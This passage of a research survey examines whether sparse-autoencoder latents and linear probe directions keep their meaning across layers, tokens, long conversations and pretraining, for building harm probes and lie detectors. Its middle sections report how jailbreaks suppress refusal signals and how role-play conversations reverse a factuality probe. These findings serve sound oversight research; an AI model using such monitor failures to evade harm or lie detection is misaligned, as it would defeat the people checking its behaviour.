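Balcells and colleagues counted a latent as passed on if some latent at the next layer had a correlation of at least 0.95 with it. By that standard, more than half of the latents disappeared at each layer, and the share rose to 80% at the later layers. Some lasted much longer. A latent for the word "panic" had a near-copy at every layer from 0 to 5, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 between adjacent layers.

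Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, got a much higher figure from the same family of GPT-2 SAEs. They counted a latent as persistent if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.3 with a decoder direction at the next layer, and beyond the first few layers, 60–70% of latents passed. The share that persists depends heavily on the standard used. A cosine of 0.3 allows an angle of 73°, while a correlation of 0.95 is so strict that differences between the two SAEs could cause many of the failures.

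The step from layer 0 to layer 1 is an exception, even by the lenient standard. About 87% of GPT-2's layer 0 latents and about 83% of Gemma-2-2B's had no close match at layer 1. GPT-2's layer 0 activations are just the embeddings, before any attention or MLP has run, so a large change of direction there isn't surprising. The latents may still detect the same things. For example, the "panic" latent kept nearly the same firing pattern across this step, with a correlation of 0.97.

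After that, the two models differ. In GPT-2, fewer latents persist from one layer to the next in the later layers than in the early ones, by both standards. In Gemma-2-2B, Cho and colleagues found that about half the latents lacked a close match between layers 1 and 2, but fewer than 5% lacked one at later steps.

Gemma's figure may be inflated because the Gemma Scope SAEs share a random seed. The SAE Match results are partial evidence against this. If the seed alone made latents match, we might expect matching latents to have the same index in each layer, but Balagansky and colleagues found a poor match when they paired latents by index.

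### How far matches extend in Gemma 2

Balagansky and colleagues matched latents from layers 10, 12 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B to those at every later layer to find out how long latents keep their meaning. They took descriptions of the latents from Neuronpedia, a public website where a language model wrote each description from the texts that activate the latent most strongly. A second language model, GPT-4o-mini, rated each pair of descriptions as different, possibly similar or the same. Similarity fell gradually but stayed substantial for about five layers. Only five layers follow layer 20, so matches from that layer can't show whether similarity lasts longer.

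They matched features in distant layers either directly or by chaining the matches between neighbouring layers. Chaining worked for nearby layers but became unreliable for distant ones, as expected, because errors compound. If 80% of the matches at each step were right, and mistakes never cancelled, only 33% of the chains would be right after five steps. Direct matching held up better, so some of the apparent change across a long chain comes from matching errors.

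Before layer 10, almost no matched pairs of latents had the same description. This is partly because the SAEs differed in sparsity. The SAEs for layers 2, 3 and 4 had on average 141, 59 and 125 latents active per token, and an SAE that uses 59 latents has to break down an activation differently from one that uses 141. With SAEs of more even sparsity, the pairs predicted the next layer's activations much better. Matched latents in the early layers also sometimes fired together, even where their descriptions disagreed.

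Balagansky and colleagues also ran a test that didn't use descriptions. They encoded the activation at one layer, swapped each latent for its partner at the next, decoded the result with the next layer's SAE and fed it to the rest of the model, skipping a layer. From layer 10 onwards, this did little harm to the model's predictions. A random pairing would have produced nonsense, so most of the important pairs must be close in direction. But by the later layers, reusing the old layer's reconstruction without any pairing did just as well. The test shows that neighbouring layers are similar, but we learn little from it about what the skipped layer would have changed.

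### Where new latents come from

Laptev and colleagues trace latents backwards. For each latent in the residual stream after a layer, they find the most similar decoder direction in each of three places: the residual stream before the layer, the output of the layer's attention and the output of its MLP. They interpret the similarities as follows.

| Similar latent in the earlier residual stream | Similar latent in the attention or MLP output | Interpretation |
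|---|---|---|
| yes | no | carried over |
| yes | yes | carried over and modified |
| no | yes | new at this layer |
| no | no | unexplained |

They then checked which of the three matched latents were active on the same token, using web text, children's stories, mathematical text and Python code. In Gemma 2 2B, the largest group of latents overall had none of the three active. This may be due to sporadic firing or bad matches, but either way the method does not identify an origin for many latents.

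The rest varied with depth. Layers 0 to 5 were unsettled and layers 6 to 15 fairly steady. From layer 16, more and more latents came from the earlier residual stream alone, and after layer 18 fewer came from the MLP alone. Llama-3.1-8B had a similar pattern, with its last stage in layers 17 to 31. Latents from attention were rare in Gemma but common in Llama, and Laptev and colleagues suspect that the attention SAEs they trained for Gemma weren't good enough.

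To test whether the matches were causal, they removed the matched latent's contribution from the activation and checked whether the later latent still fired. Removing the nearest match switched off the later latent more often than removing a random one of the five nearest. When a latent had active matches in both the residual stream and another module, they usually had to remove all of them to switch it off. So over a single layer, cosine similarity finds some, but not all, of the earlier latents that a later one depends on.

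Linking these steps gives a graph called a flow graph. One flow graph traces a latent for particle physics at layer 24 back to layer 0. From layer 8 onwards, nearly every latent on the path is described as relating to particle physics, and the descriptions shift from measurements towards theory. The feature is plausibly modified at layer 17, where the latent has a cosine similarity of 0.48 with its predecessor in the residual stream and 0.79 with an MLP latent for gauge theories. The layer 17 latent is itself described as relating to gauge bosons.

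The early part of the path is much less convincing. The layer 7 latent has a cosine similarity of only 0.30 with the previous latent, compared with 0.82 with an MLP latent about datasets. At layer 0, the description is about neglect or care in family relationships. Every latent has a nearest neighbour in the layer before it, so one can extend a path back to the first layer whether or not the feature existed there. This feature seems to have formed around layers 7 and 8 and then lasted for more than 15 layers, with some changes.

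The same caution applies to a latent at layer 12 described as "mentions of London". When other researchers steered with it strongly, the model wrote about fashion and exhibitions. Laptev and colleagues attribute this to the latents for fashion at earlier layers of the flow graph. A latent's history might therefore reveal something its label leaves out, but this is only one example, found after the fact.

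### Combination and specialisation

Balcells and colleagues also looked for later latents that combine earlier ones. A layer 2 latent for "currently" fires whenever either of two layer 1 latents for present events fires, like a logical OR. A layer 2 latent for Estonia fires almost only when two layer 1 latents are both active, like a logical AND. But the descriptions of those two layer 1 latents are "countries in the Baltic region" and "names of places, especially focusing on Estonia". The second already responds to Estonia, so the model may not be combining two separate ideas.

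Other latents become more specialised. One at layer 2 fires on "evidence" in law, economics and science, and a related one at layer 4 fires on evidence in court. This could be because the model uses attention to add context, which takes some layers, but feature splitting would produce the same pattern.

When a latent has no match at the next layer, the feature may still be present but missing from the next SAE's dictionary. To check, Balcells and colleagues took the part of the next layer's activation that its SAE failed to reconstruct and projected it onto the old latent's direction. They found no sign of the missing features. This is decent evidence that the SAE had not just missed features that kept the same direction, but the test would not detect a feature that had rotated.

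### One dictionary for every layer

Lawson and colleagues avoided having to match features between layers by training a single SAE on the activations from all layers of a model, treating each layer's activation as a separate example. Each latent has one direction and can fire at any layer. Since the residual stream carries information forward, they expected a latent to switch on at some layer and stay on in later ones.

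Over 10 million tokens, most latents were active at many layers, but for any one prompt, most were active at only one.

Both can be true, because a latent can fire at different layers on different tokens. Take one that fires only at layer 3 on half of its tokens and only at layer 9 on the other half. Pooled over tokens, the layer at which it fires has a variance of 9. For any single token the variance is 0. In general, if $L$ is the layer, weighted by how strongly the latent fires there, and $T$ is the token, then for each latent

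$$\mathrm{Var}(L) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(L \mid T)\big] + \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[L \mid T]\big).$$

The variance in the layers where a latent is active is the sum of two parts, the spread across layers for a single token and the variation in the typical layer from token to token. Lawson and colleagues found that the first part was only about 1–10% of a latent's total variance. That total was large, at 54–88% of the variance over all latents together.

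One to ten per cent still allows a latent to persist for a few layers, because it is a share of a large variance. In a 24-layer model such as Pythia-410M, activity spread evenly over the layers has a variance of about 48. If a typical latent has 70% of that, or 34, then 1–10% is between 0.34 and 3.4. A latent equally active at two neighbouring layers has a variance of 0.25, and one equally active at six has 2.9. The result therefore allows an average run of roughly two to six layers per token, which is compatible with the five layers in Gemma 2. Individual latents vary a lot around this average, and many were active at only one layer.

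A latent may switch off so soon because the feature rotates away from the latent's fixed direction. Lawson and colleagues tested this by converting each layer's activations with the tuned lens before training the SAE. Latents then stayed active over somewhat more layers for a single token, but the overall pattern was the same. The SAE might also have learned a separate copy of each latent for each layer. Few pairs of latents had high cosine similarity, which is evidence against copies that point in similar directions but doesn't rule out rotated copies. Finally, this SAE keeps only the 32 strongest latents at each layer and token, so a latent could drop out because others have grown stronger.

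### Do latents that keep their direction keep their meaning?

A latent at layer 6 could point in the same direction as one at layer 5 and still respond to something else. Cho and colleagues tested this using the Neuronpedia descriptions. They measured how many standard deviations each pair's cosine similarity was above that of random pairs, and compared the two descriptions using sentence embeddings. In GPT-2 Small, the average description similarity was 0.682 for pairs more than 50 standard deviations above chance and 0.157 for pairs less than 5 above. The gap was smaller in Gemma-2-2B, where the averages were 0.61 and 0.32.

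Latents that keep their direction across layers are therefore more likely to keep their meaning, at least at the extremes. But the strongly matched pairs were overwhelmingly latents for a single word, mostly names such as "Cruz", "Matt" and "Scott". These are the easiest cases because the name is in the input, so the model doesn't have to infer it, and a latent that fires only on "Cruz" will get a description containing "Cruz" at any layer.

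Cho and colleagues also measured single-word latents as a group, using a strict definition. Between layers 0 and 1, the directions of these latents persisted much better than those of other latents, averaging 10.7 standard deviations above chance compared with 4.0 for the others. Only 364 latents in all of GPT-2's SAEs met the definition, and 331 of those were at layer 0. A latent for deception or harmful intent should not be expected to last as well as one for "Cruz".

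Even single-word latents, which can mean the same thing in early and late layers by the firing criterion, don't have the same effect on the model's output at both depths. In Gemma-2-2B, removing one in the last quarter of the layers lowered the model's score for its word about 13 times as much as removing one in the first quarter. Removing an early one disturbed more of the layers that followed.

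### Dependence on texts and descriptions

Most of these results use automatic descriptions, which are often poor. The near-identical "panic" latents have descriptions ranging from "instances of the word 'panic'" to "words related to a sense of urgency or crisis". Another pair in GPT-2 has a correlation of 0.976, but one description is about people's names in general and the other is about the name "Don". Noisy descriptions make latents look less persistent than they are, and the effect is probably worse for abstract latents, which a model can describe in many ways.

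Balagansky and colleagues got similar ratings from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, but both models read the same descriptions, so the agreement only checks the judge. Their measure of how often paired latents fire together and the layer-skipping test are better evidence. Balcells and colleagues find wrong descriptions by looking for strongly correlated latents whose descriptions disagree.

The results also depend on the text used. In Laptev and colleagues' experiment, the mix of origins in the later layers differed between Python code and children's stories, and the same latent could have different origins on different tokens. So whether a latent is "carried over" depends on the token. Balcells and colleagues recalculated their correlations with 100 million tokens and found an average change of only 0.00019. This suggests that they had used enough text, though most of the correlations are near zero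 anyway, and the test doesn't cover other kinds of text.

Matching latents by their weights requires no test text, but the matches can still depend on the text used to train the SAEs. SAEs trained on different collections of text can have far fewer latents in common than SAEs that differ only in their random seed, even when each reconstructs activations from the other's training text reasonably well. A comparison between layers should therefore use SAEs trained on the same text.

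### Names, topics and abstract concepts

The evidence of persistence is strongest for latents that represent single words, which can last for many layers. The best estimate of how long latents last in general is about five layers, but it comes from the second half of one small model. A topic such as particle physics can last for more than 15 layers if a chain of gradually changing latents counts as a single feature. These studies provide hardly any direct evidence about abstract concepts such as harm.

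The engineer wants to go from layer 17 to layer 25, a jump of eight layers. If she were using a single SAE latent, she should look for its counterpart at layer 25 and check it on labelled examples. Her probe may do better because it can draw on many latents. If "weapon" and "poison" merge into one latent between the two layers, the search for a counterpart may fail for both, while the sum of their directions, which the probe measures, stays almost the same. That would explain how the preference direction in Gemma-3-27B could stay readable for some 30 layers when individual latents seem to last for about five.

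## Whether a direction means the same at every token and throughout a conversation

The engineer may also want to run her probe in the middle of a reply or on the fortieth turn of a conversation. Shared weights keep the coordinates fixed across tokens, but a model could still store a property only at some tokens, or store different properties at neighbouring tokens. It could also start using a direction differently once a conversation has given the model a new role.

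### Harm at one token, refusal a few tokens later

Developers wrap each message to a chat model in a template, which adds a few fixed tokens between the user's last word and the model's reply. Researchers usually read the activation at the last of these tokens. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared it with the activation at the last token of the user's instruction. They had noticed that chat models refuse far fewer harmful requests when the closing template tokens are missing.

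Models usually refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones, so ordinary examples can't separate harm from refusal. Zhao and colleagues therefore looked at the model's mistakes. They located the cluster of activations for harmful requests that the model refused and the cluster for harmless requests that it accepted, then checked which cluster each mistake was closer to. Harmful requests that the model accepted were closer to the harmful cluster at the last instruction token, but closer to the accepted cluster at the last prompt token. Harmless requests that the model refused were likewise closer to the harmless cluster at first and then to the refused cluster. So the activations were grouped by harmfulness at one token and by the model's coming response a few tokens later. The team's LessWrong post, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, adds that none of the adjacent tokens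 they checked showed the grouping by harmfulness.

Each token gives its own difference-of-means direction. Zhao and colleagues report that the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2 have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, yet adding either one makes a model refuse harmless requests. To distinguish their effects, the team added a question to each request about whether it could cause harm and told the model to reply "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request such as making a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

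A commenter on the LessWrong post objected that answering "No" to a question isn't refusing to answer it. Zhao and colleagues replied that "refusal direction" describes what the direction does, which may just be to raise the probability of words that typically begin a refusal. The experiment is good evidence that the two directions differ, but it does not establish what the refusal direction represents.

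This could be a problem for the engineer, because her probe reads the last prompt token. If the model refused nearly all of her harmful examples and accepted the rest, she may have trained a refusal detector and labelled it a harm detector. The two would give different results on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to comply with harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal high. On Qwen2, their detector based on the harmfulness clusters correctly classified 75% of jailbreaks that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier.

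Moving the probe to the last instruction token wouldn't catch every jailbreak. *HARC* (2026) reports that a jailbreak called CodeAttack suppresses both directions at the end of the prompt, and that the harmfulness direction becomes active only during the reply. The clusters show which property dominates at the last prompt token, but harmfulness may also be represented there, and a probe trained on enough of the model's mistakes might find it.

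### A task that is readable at many tokens but usable at one

Does a property keep the same direction from token to token? Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, gave Gemma 3 models worked examples, such as words paired with their antonyms, followed by a new word. In all 14 tasks, every example contained the same formatting tokens: "Q", "A", two colons and a line break.

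A linear classifier could identify the task almost perfectly from any of the format tokens, once the model had seen at least one complete example. Vocabulary may explain part of this, since a list of countries looks different from a list of fruit, but accuracy stayed high among nine tasks that used the same words.

Li and colleagues then copied activations into a prompt with no examples to see whether the model would perform the task. This usually worked with activations from the colon just before the answer, but almost always failed with those from the other format tokens, apart from a few tasks. Information about the task can therefore be readable throughout the prompt even though, for most tasks, only the activations at that colon make the model perform it.

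They also ran the frozen-probe test, training classifiers on the other format tokens in the 27-billion-parameter model and applying them without retraining to the colon before the answer. The classifiers were right every time for tasks with a single answer. For operations on lists, such as reversing three words, they were right 75–81% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. The direction for the task is thus largely the same across these tokens, although its effect on the output differs.

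Some prompts asked for two or three different tasks in a row, such as giving an antonym and then naming the company that makes a product. The activation at the colon encoded only the first task. With that activation copied to the comma before a later answer, the largest model answered correctly 0.3% of the time, compared with 41% when the activation came from the matching comma. The model seems to prepare each task just before it is needed. These tasks are short and artificial, with clean boundaries that ordinary conversation may lack.

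### Who did what to whom

In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) found a case where the choice of token determines whether a probe generalises at all. They wrote sentences about a doctor and nurse, a teacher and student, or a driver and passenger, and trained linear probes to predict whether a target person performed or received the action. They varied the word order and grammar so that the person's position in the sentence didn't reveal the answer.

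Dawlah and colleagues trained probes on three models. At the last token of the sentence, the probes were right 97.5–98.9% of the time when tested on the same word pairs they were trained on. When the probes were trained on two of the pairs and tested on the third, accuracy fell to 28.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing. At the token for the target person, accuracy on the held-out pair was 59–64%.

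Dawlah and colleagues attribute the 28% accuracy to their probing setup, although it would normally suggest that the direction had reversed, because the same thing happened with every part of the activation they tested. The choice of target probably contributes. The activation at the end of the sentence has to represent both people, so its label depends on which one is the target. If the driver helps the passenger, the label is "performs the action" when the target is the driver and the opposite when it is the passenger. Whether the driver should correspond to the doctor or to the nurse is arbitrary, and choosing the other person as the target in the test pair would have turned 28% into 72%. This ambiguity doesn't arise at a person's own token.

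Even there, the shared direction is weak. A probe trained on a random 16-dimensional projection of the activation scored 57.5–71.3% on new pairs, about as well as one trained on the full activation. This suggests that much of what the full probe learned was specific to the words it had seen. A harm probe tested only on new sentences about familiar topics could look equally good for the same reason.

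### A factuality direction that reverses

A direction's meaning may also depend on the earlier conversation, even when the token is of the same kind. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this mainly on Gemma 3 27B in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They wrote yes/no questions on general facts, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, and balanced them so that "yes" was right half the time. For each question, they gave the model both answers in turn, as though it had replied, and recorded its activation on the word "Yes" or "No". They then fitted a logistic regression to predict from these activations whether the answer was true.

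To measure how well the resulting direction separates true answers from false ones, they used a margin score:

$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \big[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\big].$$

Here $\phi$ is the probe's score, $a_i^+$ is the true answer to question $q_i$ and $a_i^-$ is the false one. If the true answer scores 3 and the false one −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If a conversation lowers every score by 4, the margin stays the same, because the change cancels in the subtraction. A negative margin means that false answers score higher than true ones overall. A uniform shift can't cause this, but it happens when the class directions in two contexts are opposite. Because the margin is a sum, it can turn negative even if some questions don't reverse.

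Lampinen and colleagues began by telling the model that it was opposite day and that it should give the opposite of the real answer to every question. They then showed it two examples of reversed answers. The margin on new factual questions turned negative. A direction for ethical answers reversed too, and both results held in Qwen3 14B.

The probe may have learned which answer the model was supposed to give rather than which answer was true. Lampinen and colleagues therefore refitted it on training data that also included the opposite-day versions of the questions, still labelled by what is really true. The new direction had to work whether or not the model was playing the game, and they used the refitted probe for the main experiments that follow.

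Lampinen and colleagues tested it on two conversations: a published exchange about whether a language model is conscious, and one in which the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. Gemma had written neither, so they replayed both as if it had. The margin stayed positive throughout for general facts, but in both conversations it turned negative for questions about the conversation's topic. The result was similar when they held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself.

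The model's own answers changed along with the probe. The table gives the percentage that were correct in each context.

| Questions | No earlier conversation | Opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not reported |
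| Chakras | 77.8% | not reported | not reported | 0% |

This is a problem for using the probe as a lie detector. After the chakras conversation, the model got every question about chakras wrong, and on those questions the probe tended to score the wrong answers as the factual ones. The chakras result is easier to interpret than the one on machine consciousness, because people disagree about the right answers to some questions about machine consciousness.

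The probe stayed fairly stable on general facts, so testing it on them would not have revealed the reversal. Some of that stability came from the choice of layer, which Lampinen and colleagues based partly on how well the probe handled general facts after these same conversations. But the order of the conditions was the same at every layer they analysed. The reversal was present as soon as factuality became decodable, about a third of the way through the network, and persisted in the later layers, so reading a different layer would not have avoided it.

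### What makes the reversal stronger or weaker

The reversal depends on more than the topic. Lampinen and colleagues had the model play both sides of an argument about whether it was conscious, and after a few turns the margin swung back and forth with the side the model was playing. When the model instead wrote a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, the margin hardly moved. A story about a conscious language model named Gemma moved it more, but still much less than the conversations did.

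In a further test, they added a turn to the chakras conversation in which the user asked the model to review its replies and the model criticised them. The margin on chakras moved back towards the truth but didn't become positive. Unexpectedly, the margin on general facts fell, though the model still answered 94.8% of those questions correctly.

The reversal was somewhat weaker in the smaller 12-billion-parameter Gemma, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little reliable change. Size itself may explain this, or the smallest model may make less use of a long conversation.

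The effect of steering could also reverse. For this experiment, Lampinen and colleagues fitted a separate direction at the token before the answer, to predict whether "yes" was correct. Adding the direction made the model say "yes" more often when there was no earlier conversation, and also after the consciousness conversation. After the chakras conversation, adding it made the model say "yes" *less* often to questions about chakras.

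Lampinen and colleagues list several limitations. They tested few conversations and few concepts, because each conversation needs its own questions. The main probe reads the activation after the answer has already appeared, so they can't easily test whether that representation causes the answer. The steering experiment doesn't test this either, because it uses a different token. Asking the question might itself change the role the model is playing. They also don't know what mechanism produces the reversal.

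A probe can fail in longer contexts without reversing. *Why2Speak* (2026) describes probes that decode whether a model should intervene in a group conversation. A probe trained on three-line reconstructions of the situations performed close to chance on complete conversations. Probes trained on the complete conversations could decode the decision, especially after the model had reasoned about it.

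### Did the direction change, or was the label wrong?

According to one reading of the Gemma results, the direction changed its meaning. The argument has three premises:

1. With no earlier conversation, the direction represented truth.
2. After the chakras conversation, false answers about chakras scored higher than true ones.
3. A direction that ranks false answers above true ones does not represent truth.

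On the rival reading, the direction always represented what the model's current role would assert, rather than truth. At the start of the conversation, that role is a helpful assistant that answers truthfully, so a probe can't tell the two properties apart. On this reading, the label "factuality" was wrong from the beginning, and the conversation only exposed the mistake. Psychologists would call this a problem of construct validity, meaning that a test doesn't measure what it is named for.

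The role reading makes more specific predictions, and they are correct. General facts should survive the chakras conversation, because a spiritual guru still agrees that sound can't cross a vacuum. Scores should alternate when the model plays both sides of an argument. A story should have little effect, because the storyteller doesn't endorse what happens in it. The idea that the direction changed its meaning is compatible with these results but doesn't predict them. Lampinen and colleagues also favour role-play as the explanation, although they describe the representations themselves as changing.

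The opposite-day control seems to rule the role reading out. The retrained probe prefers true answers on opposite day, when the role requires false ones, so it can't simply measure what the role would assert. But a person playing the opposite-day game still knows the truth. The control separates what is true from what the character *says*, and leaves it tied to what the character *believes*:

| Situation | Character gives the true answer | Character believes the true answer | Retrained probe favours the true answer |
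|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | yes | yes | yes |
| Opposite day | no | yes | yes, by design |
| General fact after the chakras conversation | yes | yes | yes |
| Question about chakras after that conversation | no | no | no |

The probe's output matches the character's beliefs in every row. A direction that represents what the current character believes would therefore pass the opposite-day control and still reverse in the chakras conversation.

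Passing the control also doesn't guarantee that the probe's score is independent of what the character would say. Suppose the score is $2T + R$, where $T$ is +1 for a true answer and −1 for a false one, and $R$ starts at +1 for an answer that fits the role and −1 for one that doesn't. On an ordinary question, the true answer scores $2 + 1 = 3$. On opposite day it scores $2 - 1 = 1$, which is still positive, so the probe passes. If a long conversation makes the role signal three times as strong, the true answer scores $2 - 3 = -1$ and the probe reverses. Passing in one short game is therefore little evidence that the probe would work in a more absorbing role.

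Two results fit the role reading less well. On that reading, the model's criticism of its own replies should have restored the assistant's views, but the margin on chakras only partly recovered. The steering result is harder to explain. If a direction always means "my role would say yes", adding it should produce more "yes" answers in any role, but after the chakras conversation it produced fewer. Judged by its later effect, that direction did change its meaning. However, it was a different direction from the one in the main experiments, and its effect reversed in only one of the two conversations.

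### Is there a direction that ignores the role?

If the original probe had the wrong label, that label might fit another direction. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) searched for such a direction in three models, including Gemma 3 27B. They used short prompts to have the models play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and collected 8,916 true and false answers. They defined a lie as a statement that contradicts what the default assistant consistently says when it has no reason to lie.

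Many of the eight earlier probes they tested did badly, particularly when the true and false answers both followed the same character prompt. This comparison is fairer because a probe can't score well just by detecting the prompt. They then built three sets of questions in which truth conflicts with another property. In the first, the false answer is the more likely continuation. In the second, the false answer follows a formatting instruction and the true one breaks it. The third tests something opposite day does not, using characters who privately hold a false belief and may or may not express it, such as Nora, who believes that 7 × 6 = 13. Every earlier probe failed on at least one of the three sets.

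Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a simple linear probe on elementary facts, with added examples in which the answers conflict with an instruction. It passed all three tests and best separated true from false answers across the characters. So the models seem to keep a signal for what the default assistant treats as true while they play another character, and a linear probe can find it if the training data separate truth from features that usually occur with it. This makes the mislabelling account more plausible, but it doesn't settle what happened in the chakras conversation, because a one-line prompt may produce a much weaker role than many turns of dialogue.

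*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) also found that role-play can change what a model says without much changing its scores on a truth probe. The study had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin, then ran the probe on claims that the person would have accepted but that we now know are false, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light. Neither a detailed character prompt nor a series of biographical examples changed the scores much, although the prompt reliably changed what the model said. The prompt still had some effect on the scores, since for all 15 characters, false claims that the character would have believed kept higher scores than false claims that he would have rejected.

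The placement of the claims probably doesn't explain why these probes stayed steady while Lampinen and colleagues' reversed. Sturgeon and colleagues put each claim in the user's message, so the model was reading it rather than asserting it, but their results didn't change significantly when they moved the claims to the model's own turn. The studies also differ in their models, their probes and the length of the role-play, and any of these could matter. Running von Klinski and colleagues' probe on the chakras conversation would be a good next test. If it still tracked the truth, the original probe was mislabelled as a factuality probe. If it reversed as well, anyone who favours the role reading would need to explain why it had passed the test with Nora.

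### Sparse autoencoders and the passage of time

SAEs face a version of the same problem, because researchers usually label a latent once and then apply the label at every token. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, argue that the way SAEs are trained also ignores how language unfolds. The training loss adds up a separate term for each token:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big( \lVert x_t - D z_t \rVert^2 + \lambda R(z_t) \Big).$$

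Here $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$, $z_t$ lists how strongly each latent fires, $D$ is the dictionary of directions and $R$ is the sparsity penalty. In Bayesian terms, minimising this loss means looking for the most probable latents given the activations, and the penalty plays the part of a prior, an assumption about which latents are likely before seeing the data. Because the penalty is a sum over tokens, the prior is a product:

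$$P(z_1, \dots, z_T) \propto \prod_{t=1}^{T} e^{-\lambda R(z_t)}.$$

Probabilities multiply like this only when events are independent. Under this prior, a "wedding" latent that fired on the last 20 tokens is no more likely to fire on the next one. The expected number of active latents is also the same at token 5 as at token 500.

Lubana and colleagues found, however, that the number of dimensions real activations occupy grows steadily through a text, and that the activations of the previous 500 tokens can account for up to 80% of the variance in the current one. They also proved that an SAE limited to no more latents than the activations have local dimensions must switch between different sets of latents even for neighbouring points. Part of what looks like a changing representation over a conversation could therefore be feature splitting.

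The independence argument has limited force because a prior is only a preference. If the activations contain "wedding" at 20 tokens in a row, an SAE can fire the latent at all 20. The argument also doesn't predict that a latent will reverse its meaning, as happened in Gemma, because it concerns when latents fire and not what a fixed direction tracks.

Lubana and colleagues' alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation into a part that an attention layer can predict from earlier tokens and the rest, which an SAE describes. On Gemma-2-2B, it reconstructs activations about as well as the best ordinary SAE, with an error of 0.139 for both on web text. The predictable part follows slow changes in the activations much more closely than the SAEs do, with a similarity of 0.75 compared with 0.35–0.37, where 1 is a perfect match. In stories, it groups tokens by event, while the SAEs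 mostly group them by word.

One test uses a task from Park and colleagues (2025), in which words get arbitrary positions on a graph and the prompt is a random walk between neighbouring words. After enough of the walk, the model's activations for the words rearrange within the prompt to match the graph, although nothing in pretraining connected "apple" with "car" in that way. The predictable part recovered this layout clearly, while the SAEs recovered it only partly. For four of the nine words, replacing the word's code with another word's code changed the model's next-word predictions as the graph implied. No other method's codes allowed such edits.

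Four out of nine is a modest success, and Lubana and colleagues present the method as a first example that others should improve. It works best in the middle layers, and in a late layer of a Llama model the predictable part no longer dominated. It also uses one dictionary for every token, so if a direction began to favour false answers halfway through a conversation, its dictionary entry would keep the old label.

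## How features and their directions move during pretraining

Training changes a model's weights, whereas moving to another layer, token or conversation only changes which activations a probe reads. A direction found in one checkpoint may therefore represent something else in the next, or nothing at all. The weights change most during pretraining, and research models such as Pythia come with enough saved checkpoints for researchers to track how features and their directions change.

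### Representational drift in brains

Neuroscientists met this problem first, and they call it representational drift when the brain's response to the same thing changes over days or weeks while behaviour stays the same. *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* (Yuan, Serences and Aoi, 2026) describes an experiment by Driscoll and colleagues on mice that could already run a T-shaped maze almost perfectly. Neurons in the mice's posterior parietal cortex gradually changed which part of the maze they responded to. A decoder trained on one day's recordings therefore did increasingly worse on recordings from later days.

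*Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* (2025) lists four common ways to measure drift in neural activity. One is to fit a decoder on one day and reuse it on another, as with a frozen probe. The other three are to look for falling correlations between firing rates, changes in what single cells respond to most, and neurons that gradually become active or inactive. Nobody knows for certain how behaviour stays stable despite this drift. *Stable task information from an unstable neural population* (2020) describes one theory, that the activity drifts mainly along directions that carry no information about the task. Similarly, a linear probe's output would not change if activations drifted at right angles to its weights.

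The analogy with brains partly fails because brains change continually, while a trained network's weights stay fixed until someone updates them. Running the same prompt through the same checkpoint a month later gives the same activations, apart from rounding error.

Her probe's scores can still drift if her users start writing different prompts. Yuan and colleagues found a similar effect with eye movements. They had 14 adults look at the same photographs in six sessions over a few weeks, and their gaze patterns gradually changed. The researchers then dimmed the parts of each photograph that a participant had looked at the least and ran the dimmed photographs through a vision network with fixed weights. The further apart two sessions were, the more the network's activations differed. Some of the drift in brain recordings may therefore come from changes in what the animal looks at. To avoid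 this problem in language models, researchers run the same text through every checkpoint.

The mice's behaviour also stayed the same, whereas a model in pretraining gets better at almost everything. If a direction moves while the model is learning grammar, the movement may be part of that learning. For language models, the term "drift" is therefore best reserved for cases where a property stays decodable while its encoding changes.

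### Three ways to follow a feature

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, developed SAE-Track, which starts each checkpoint's SAE from the trained weights of the previous checkpoint's SAE. Each latent starts from the latent with the same number in the previous SAE, so researchers can follow it across checkpoints by its number. The later SAEs also need less than a twentieth of the usual training.

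Xu and colleagues justify this with a theorem. If the learning rate is $\eta$, the gradient is never longer than $G$, and the activations change at most $L$ times as fast as the weights, then one step of gradient descent moves an activation by at most about $\eta L G$. This explains why the method might work but doesn't guarantee that it does. Most Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, which makes the bound 1,000 times looser, and the theorem assumes plain gradient descent rather than Adam.

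SAE-Track starts training each checkpoint's SAE from the previous one, which biases it towards finding continuity. This removes a lot of noise, since SAEs trained on the same activations from different seeds can learn quite different latents. However, a latent may keep its index after its feature has disappeared and another has replaced it.

Ge and colleagues instead trained one crosscoder on all their checkpoints. Each latent has one firing pattern across all checkpoints but a separate direction for each, so the method suits features whose directions rotate during training. However, a feature that starts to fire on different inputs looks like two features.

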